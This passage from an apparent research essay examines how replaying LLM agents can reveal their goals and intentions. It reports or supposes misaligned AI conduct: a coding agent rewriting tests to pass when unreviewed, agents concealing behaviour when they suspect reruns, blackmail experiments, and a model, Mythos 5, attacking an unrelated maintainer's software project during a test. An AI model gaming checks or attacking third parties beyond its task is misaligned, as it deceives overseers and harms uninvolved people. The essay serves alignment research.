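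Beckmann and Butlin argue for the virtual instance over the thread. They answer Birch by pointing to the key-value cache, which carries far more information from step to step than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 × 80 × 100), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the stored information resembles a plan. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line.

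If a conversation moves to another server, the new server normally rebuilds the cache from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin think this can be described either as a new instance reconstructing its predecessor's history or as one instance continuing after an interruption. Both descriptions fit the same computations, so the choice between them looks like a matter of definition.

A replay that starts from a saved transcript rebuilds the agent from its records, but so does ordinary operation, so it would be odd to hold this against replay in particular. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the underlying model keeps no state of its own between calls, so any lasting identity has to come from external records. If rebuilding the agent from its records produced a new unit, the coding agent could become a new unit several times within its original run.

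Replay does differ from a change of server in that the original run has already continued. After the change to the run, there are two continuations, one in which the agent rewrites the test and perhaps one in which it does not. These can't be the same individual. But the causal comparison only requires the unit to be the same up to the change, since Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) describe two futures of one starting point.

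Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, separate these questions. In their account, an agent's self consists of its memories, beliefs and goals and the way they guide its behaviour, regardless of how they came about. An agent restored to a saved state has the self of that state, and two copies start with the same self and then diverge. Each copy is still a separate candidate for moral concern. This matters when counting the beings an experiment might harm, but it does not affect the causal comparison.

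Their account also allows sameness to come in degrees, but partial sameness is not enough for a unit-level counterfactual. Two agents with almost identical memories may be practically the same self, yet a small difference between them can still reverse a choice between closely matched options.

### Altered inputs and forced actions

One could object that the altered input is part of what identifies the agent. *Position* (2025) argues that for an agent consisting only of calls to a language model, without memory or tools, it is unclear how to distinguish the agent from the model, the user's prompts or the environment that the text describes. If the prompt is part of the agent's identity, removing the sentence about review creates a different agent, and no replay can show what the original would have done without that sentence.

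This objection would also rule out most ordinary experiments. Fertilising a plot changes its soil, but it is still the same plot. The researcher defines the unit by everything settled before the treatment, excluding the treatment itself. For the coding agent, u includes the weights, the files and the rest of the instructions, but not whether the sentence about review is present.

The objection is stronger when the change is larger. If a researcher replaces an instruction that gives the agent its name, character and values, it may be misleading to say that the same agent would have acted differently. Imbens and Rubin note that their framework can handle race if the researcher specifies the intervention, such as changing the ethnicity on a CV. Similarly, replacing the instruction has a well-defined effect on what the program does, whether or not we call the result the same agent.

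Forced actions can also give the agent a history that it would almost never produce itself. Suppose a researcher makes the agent apologise to the user before it touches the test, although it would do so in only one draw in a thousand. The agent then has to continue from text that it may not treat as its own. Yoshizawa and Kanai cite experiments by Asvin and Lindsey in which post-trained models responded differently to their own text than to text from other models. In the blackmail experiments described earlier, sentences written by the experimenters also had less influence than sentences the model had produced itself.

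A forced action has a definite result, but it may differ from the result when the agent chooses the same action. Imbens and Rubin treat a similar difference in medicine as a hidden version of the treatment, since patients who chose a drug may act differently afterwards from patients who had no choice. A researcher who wants to study the chosen action can redraw that step until the agent apologises by itself, which takes 1,000 draws on average at that rate. But redrawing replaces the recorded noise at that step, so the result no longer belongs to the run with its original noise. Deleting a sentence from the instructions mostly avoids the problem, because the agent didn't write the instructions.

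### Memory, updates and detection

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a company may train a model further after the original run. A rerun with the new notes or weights uses a different unit, even if the product has the same name. To rerun the same unit, the researcher has to save the original notes and weights and restore them along with everything else. If the weights change during the run, the researcher also has to reproduce the training steps. Whether a researcher has overcome these practical difficulties is a factual question.

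An agent might also notice that it is in a rerun and change its behaviour, but only if something differs from the original run. In an exact unedited replay nothing differs, so if the agent suspects a rerun, it also suspected one the first time. *The Artificial Self* (2026) notes that a person who rolls back a conversation keeps what they learned from the first attempt, while the restored AI doesn't know there was one.

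An altered replay gives weaker grounds for treating the rerun agent as the same unit. The new text may look like a test, or the agent may look up the date on a live website or find an account that the first run created. Its reaction then becomes part of the measured effect. A researcher can replace the sentence about review with an unimportant one and see whether the agent starts to mention tests, although an agent could notice without saying so. *The Artificial Self* adds that an AI that people can reset has reason to reveal less and to follow fixed policies. Such caution would affect both the original run and the replay, so the comparison would still be fair.

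### Does the missing outcome have empirical content?

A more radical objection is that there is no fact about the missing outcome for a replay to discover. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argues that nobody can observe a counterfactual or test modelling assumptions about one, although people's conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, explains this with aspirin. I can find out how long my headache lasts with a tablet or without one, but logic prevents me from doing both, so no conceivable measurement could give the difference. Dawid calls a claim potentially physical if better theories or equipment might make it testable, and "fundamentally metaphysical" if logic rules out any test. He places some claims about potential outcomes in the second category, because two models can agree on everything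 observable and still imply different causal conclusions.

Pearl replies that a counterfactual is shorthand for a prediction. Nobody can pass two different currents through one resistor at the same moment, but Ohm's law gives the voltage that the other current would have produced, and anyone can test the law. Similarly, if aspirin cured someone's last headache, it should be more likely than average to help with the next one. The aspirin test assumes that the person's characteristics stay the same, and Imbens and Rubin's warning applies to that assumption. With a restored program, the researcher can largely check it.

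Replay with the random number held fixed also distinguishes the two shortcut-taking programs described earlier, which no number of ordinary trials can do. Dawid thought this kind of measurement inconceivable. He is still right that one execution can't both include the sentence and omit it. If the unit is Monday's execution, Y_c(u) remains unobservable, but so is what the calculator would have shown yesterday. If the unit is a state that a researcher can restore, the researcher can measure both outcomes by running the agent from that state once with the sentence and once without it.

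Hanti Lin (2024) notes in *The Logic of Counterfactuals* that Dawid's objection closely resembles the philosopher David Lewis's earlier criticism of Robert Stalnaker. Stalnaker accepted conditional excluded middle, which implies that either the coding agent would have rewritten the test if the sentence had been absent, or it would not have. Both statements may be false if the unit excludes the noise, because the agent might have done either. Including the noise gives the program exactly one output without the sentence, so exactly one of the statements is true.

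Even if the missing outcome is a fact, not every decision should depend on it. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls a recent proposal by Pearl and others for choosing patients' treatments "dangerously misguided" and defends traditional statistical decision theory. That advice suits a developer choosing instructions for future agents, but not the customer whose code the agent damaged. Imbens and Rubin point out that courts award damages by comparing a person's actual position with the position they would have been in without the harmful act, and these are two potential outcomes of one unit.

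## What replay adds to evidence about an agent's goals

The customer whose code the agent damaged wants to know about one run, but most claims about an agent's goals cover many. Suppose someone suspects that the coding agent aims to make tests pass, not to produce working code, and repairs the code only when somebody might check. That claim covers tasks the agent has never seen. If the agent leaves the test alone when the sentence about review is removed, the result fits the suspicion, but it also fits an agent that nearly always repairs code and took a shortcut this once.

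To tell such explanations apart, an investigator needs to put the agent in situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions and measure how often it takes each one. Measuring these rates under intervention doesn't require exact replay.

### A maze where two goals look the same

Déletang and colleagues, who rewrote the agent loop as deterministic functions, also ran experiments on small game-playing agents. In one, an agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to reach a reward pill. The floor is grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes each floor type always goes with the same pill position, so an agent can succeed by following either the pill or the floor. The researchers trained agent A only on the ordinary mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. They then changed the pill's position and the floor independently.

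| Probability of turning | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, in ordinary mazes with the pill on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Right, in ordinary mazes with the pill on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Left, when the experimenters put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Right, when the experimenters put the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Left, when they laid the floor that usually goes with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
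| Right, when they laid the floor that usually goes with right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

In the ordinary mazes, both agents seem to be looking for the pill. Once the experimenters moved it, only agent B still followed it. (The estimates start from a flat prior, so even an agent that never made a mistake would score slightly below 1.)

The last two rows show that, on a given floor, agent A almost always turned the same way wherever the pill was. If the pill was on each side equally often, its position can have changed the turn in at most about 2% of runs. Overall, agent A turned left with probability 0.536 when the pill was on the left and 0.527 when it was on the right. Rates this close to 0.5 could suggest indecision, or a pill that matters in only some runs. By the bounds from the section on repeated runs, these two rates alone would allow the pill's position to change the turn in as many as 94%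 of runs, about half of them towards the pill and half away from it.

So the experimenters could draw a conclusion about nearly every individual run without matching any random numbers. They had to think of the floor, though. Déletang and colleagues point out that it was easy to spot in this maze, but that an analyst can't count on that in general.

### One observed run and an assumed population

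Another of their experiments starts from a single observation. Two identical rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill behind a closed gate. One gate opens at random, and an unknown agent goes in and takes the red pill. Would it have taken the red pill if the other gate had opened?

Déletang and colleagues answered this without rerunning the agent.

1. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and measured how reliably each did so.
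2. They assumed that the unknown agent was one of these two types, with equal probability.
3. From the red pill, they calculated a probability of 0.996 that it was the red type.
4. They then calculated a probability of 0.992 that it would have taken the red pill in the other room.

The last figure equals 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004. The first product is the chance that the agent is the red type and takes red again, and the second is the chance that it is the green type and makes the same mistake again. The formula thus treats the choice in the other room as a fresh draw from an agent of the same probable type, without carrying over the noise of the observed run.

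The result also depends on step 2. Suppose there were a third type, as common as the others, that takes red behind the gate that opened and green behind the other gate. The observed run would fit this type and the red type equally well, and the answer would fall from 0.992 to about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues accept this limitation. They hold that counterfactual claims about an agent that nobody can rerun need a reference population of similar agents, and that nobody can verify these claims empirically.

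They write that someone with access to the agent and its environment could instead reset the episode, open the other gate and watch what the agent does. This would make the assumed population unnecessary, because the agent's own behaviour would distinguish the red type from the third type.

But the replay would show only which pill this agent takes in one more room. An agent that always goes to the pill in one corner would also take red twice if the rooms had the same layout. Before concluding that the agent prefers red, the experimenters would have to swap the pills and try other layouts, and each of those tests is an ordinary intervention.

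### When a counterfactual is just an intervention

Even in the reset, it is not obvious that the original run contributes anything. Suppose the agent's policy is deterministic, so that its action is a = π(x), where x is the complete input, including instructions, history and tool results. In the original run the input was x and the action a. For another input x′, the agent would have done π(x′), so

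P(A_x′ = a′ | x, a) = P(a′ | do(x′)),

and both sides equal 1 if π(x′) = a′ and 0 otherwise. The original run appears on the left but makes no difference to the answer. Someone who had never heard of that run could give the program x′ and get the same result. The argument extends to a whole run if the environment is deterministic too and starts from a known state. The unit-level counterfactual then collapses into the result of an intervention.

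If the agent samples its actions, we have to write a = f(x, ω), where ω is the noise. The collapse then fails, because the policy doesn't determine which actions the same ω produces at x and x′. That depends on the coupling, as with the two shortcut-taking programs.

Counting ω as part of the input makes f deterministic and the altered replay an intervention again, but this relabeling doesn't change the evidence. The pairing of outcomes still comes from f, and two samplers can implement the same policy with different versions of f.

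Exact replay restores an agent's state and reuses the same random numbers, but an investigator can do either without the other. Restoring the state returns the agent to a particular history, which is valuable if the agent rewrites tests only after several failed repairs, since fresh runs might rarely get that far. The investigator can then measure how often each outcome follows from that history by running the agent with new random numbers. Reusing the same random numbers saves computation and shows which outcome under one condition goes with which outcome under the other, but it adds nothing else.

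### Could a goal depend on the sampler?

Suppose, as before, that the agent rewrites the test in 30% of runs with the sentence about review and 10% without it. Deleting the sentence might change the outcome in 20% of runs with one sampler and 40% with another, even though both use the same weights and give the same two rates. If the way a sampler pairs runs with and without the sentence were evidence about goals, the agent's goals might seem more sensitive to review with the second sampler.

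It is hard to see what that could mean. In new runs with fresh noise, one agent takes each action as often as the other in every situation, even those nobody has tried. So any claim about goals that predicts something about one agent's future behaviour must predict the same about the other's.

In a standard language model, past sampling noise affects later computation only through the tokens it helped select, and the agent has no access to future noise. Any plan or preference the agent has at a given moment must therefore depend only on its weights and its input so far, although future noise can affect whether the agent acts on it.

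An agent might run a command that prints a random number and then act on the number. The number is then part of the agent's input, so this case is not an exception. The agent's policy includes a response to each number, and measuring how often the agent takes each action after seeing that number would reveal the response.

Suppose that in 30% of runs the agent writes early on that it will get the test to pass by any means, and then rewrites the test. In the other runs, it plans to repair the code and does so. Chance selected the plan, but after that the agent seems to have an aim that it doesn't have in other runs of the same weights. An investigator who looked only at the overall 30% would miss this. They could find it by restoring a state just after each kind of plan and measuring how often the agent rewrites the test from there. If the rates are 97% and 1%, the plan strongly affects what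 the agent does. This method requires the restored history but not the original noise.

If a goal shapes behaviour across situations, it is a property of the policy, or of the policy together with a particular history. Rates of behaviour are then enough evidence about it, provided they are measured in the right situations and from the right histories.

### Rates from a restarted incident

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) used this approach to study a cybersecurity test from July 2026. During the test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model had described the maintainer as simulated, which raises the question of whether it would have continued if it had been told the maintainer was real.

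In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the model submitted the code, using a summary of the work up to that point. They added 0 to 16 clarifications to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Another model simulated all tool replies, so no action reached the internet. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, running 25 continuations for each, and averaged over random selections of the clarifications.

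The attack rate did not fall as the clarifications accumulated. With all 16 in place, the model continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. The model had apparently taken in the clarifications, because when asked separately, with about four in place, it already answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

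These figures are all rates across runs. No continuation shows what the July run itself would have done, because the continuations did not reuse the original noise, the tools were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues had removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary in every condition.

The rates are extreme enough, though, to limit what could have happened in individual runs of the simulation. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%, so the 16 clarifications could have prevented the attack in at most about 11% of runs, whatever the coupling, while the instruction not to attack prevented it in roughly 88%. Shared noise would add very little support to a claim about how this model responds to such information in this situation.

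### Explaining a single act

People, however, assign responsibility for particular acts. If the coding agent would have rewritten the customer's test even without the sentence about review, the person who wrote that sentence is less responsible, even if the sentence has a large average effect. Judging this requires Y_c(u) for the run in question, or rates so close to 0 and 1 that they leave little doubt about it.

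*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention using counterfactuals. Roughly, an agent took action a in order to bring about outcome o if some alternative a′ would have served it equally well, had o been certain to follow from a′ too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to receive it anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

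For the coding agent, a is rewriting the test, a′ is leaving it alone, and o is a passing test. If leaving the test alone would be just as good for the agent once the test was certain to pass, the agent rewrote it to make it pass. An investigator can approximate this check by restoring the state before the rewrite, telling the agent that the test will pass regardless, and measuring how often the agent still rewrites the test.

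Déletang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a key. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent needs the key to open it. They trained one agent with both open and closed doors and another with only closed doors. Both agents nearly always got the reward.

| Probability of picking up the key | Trained with both | Trained only with closed doors |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters closed the door | 0.998 | 0.998 |
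| Experimenters opened the door | 0.513 | 0.996 |

The first agent picked up the key about half as often when it didn't need to, which suggests that it collected the key at least partly to open the door. The second took the key either way, perhaps out of habit, or perhaps because it had never met an open door in training and so hadn't learned that it could skip the key. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with intention as defined by the agent's own beliefs and utility, if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Real agents may meet neither condition, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

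Déletang and colleagues also calculated how much the door affected the reward through the key alone. The first agent got the reward with probability 0.979 when they made it take the key and 0.497 when they prevented it. Weighting these by how often it took the key gives

- door closed: 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
- door open: 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

The difference is 0.234 for the first agent and about 0.001 for the second. This difference is a path-specific counterfactual, but it was obtained entirely from rates under intervention.

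An agent can have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but who would not give for any one of these benefits alone. Their refined definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, would make another action just as good. An investigator who guarantees one outcome at a time could see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that none of the outcomes was a reason.

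Their final refinement considers individual runs. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If that submarine reaches the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy had signalled. Suppose 20% of signals are lost and half of those submarines reach the minefield anyway. Then 90% of all submarines reach it, but for one in nine of these, the signal made no difference. To tell whether a particular submarine is one of them, we need to know what it would have done under a different signal with everything else the same.

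In this framework, a policy that acts at random is a deterministic function with a private random seed, so the "setting" in which an agent intends an outcome can include the agent's sampling noise. That makes the setting the same kind of thing as u in an exact replay. But Ward and colleagues measure how good an action is by its expected utility, averaged over settings. Their account therefore uses rates to show what the agent was aiming at and the single run to show whether its action brought the outcome about.

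The single run is not enough by itself to establish intention. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. A perfect replay without the drive would show that the drive caused the death, yet Louis did not intend to kill anyone by running over the pedestrian. Intention also depends on what the agent believed, and a replay provides evidence about beliefs only if the researcher changes what the agent reads and the agent responds.

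### Agency as a capacity to adapt

On another account, no experiment on fixed weights can fully answer the question. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems whose policy would change if their actions came to have different effects on the world. They illustrate this with a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up where it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore yields the cheese with probability

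0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed put but the ice made it slip 75% of the time.

An experimenter can test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by making the cheese independent of that position. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

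The timing of a change matters because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a system can adapt to an intervention made before it settles on its policy but not to one made afterwards. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a game-playing policy as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose weights no longer change.

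An altered replay intervenes after training and keeps the weights fixed. It can show what the finished policy does in the new situation, but not how training would have shaped the policy if rewriting tests had never been rewarded. Finding that out requires retraining the model under changed conditions. Even then, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for identifying agents takes only interventional distributions as input, so it needs rates across many runs rather than matched pairs.

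A language model is a less clear case than a thermostat, since it can read about a change and respond within the same conversation. Suppose the software secretly reverses any change to a test. In an exact replay, the coding agent will still rewrite the test, whatever its goals, because nothing in its input has changed up to that point. If the researcher tells the agent that rewrites will have no effect, it may stop, which would be some evidence that it rewrote the test for the effect. But it might also stop because the notice reminds it that someone is protecting the tests. A similar notice that rewrites will take effect would be a useful comparison.

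Such a test shows how the existing weights respond to new information. The maze experiment is a small example of the other kind of adaptation, in which training changes the weights. Déletang and colleagues trained the same type of network on two sets of mazes. Agent A, trained where the floor always predicted the pill, learned to follow the floor, while the agent trained where it did not learned to follow the pill. Replaying agent A alone could have shown that it ignored the pill, but not that the same training method would have produced an agent that followed the pill if the mazes had been more varied.
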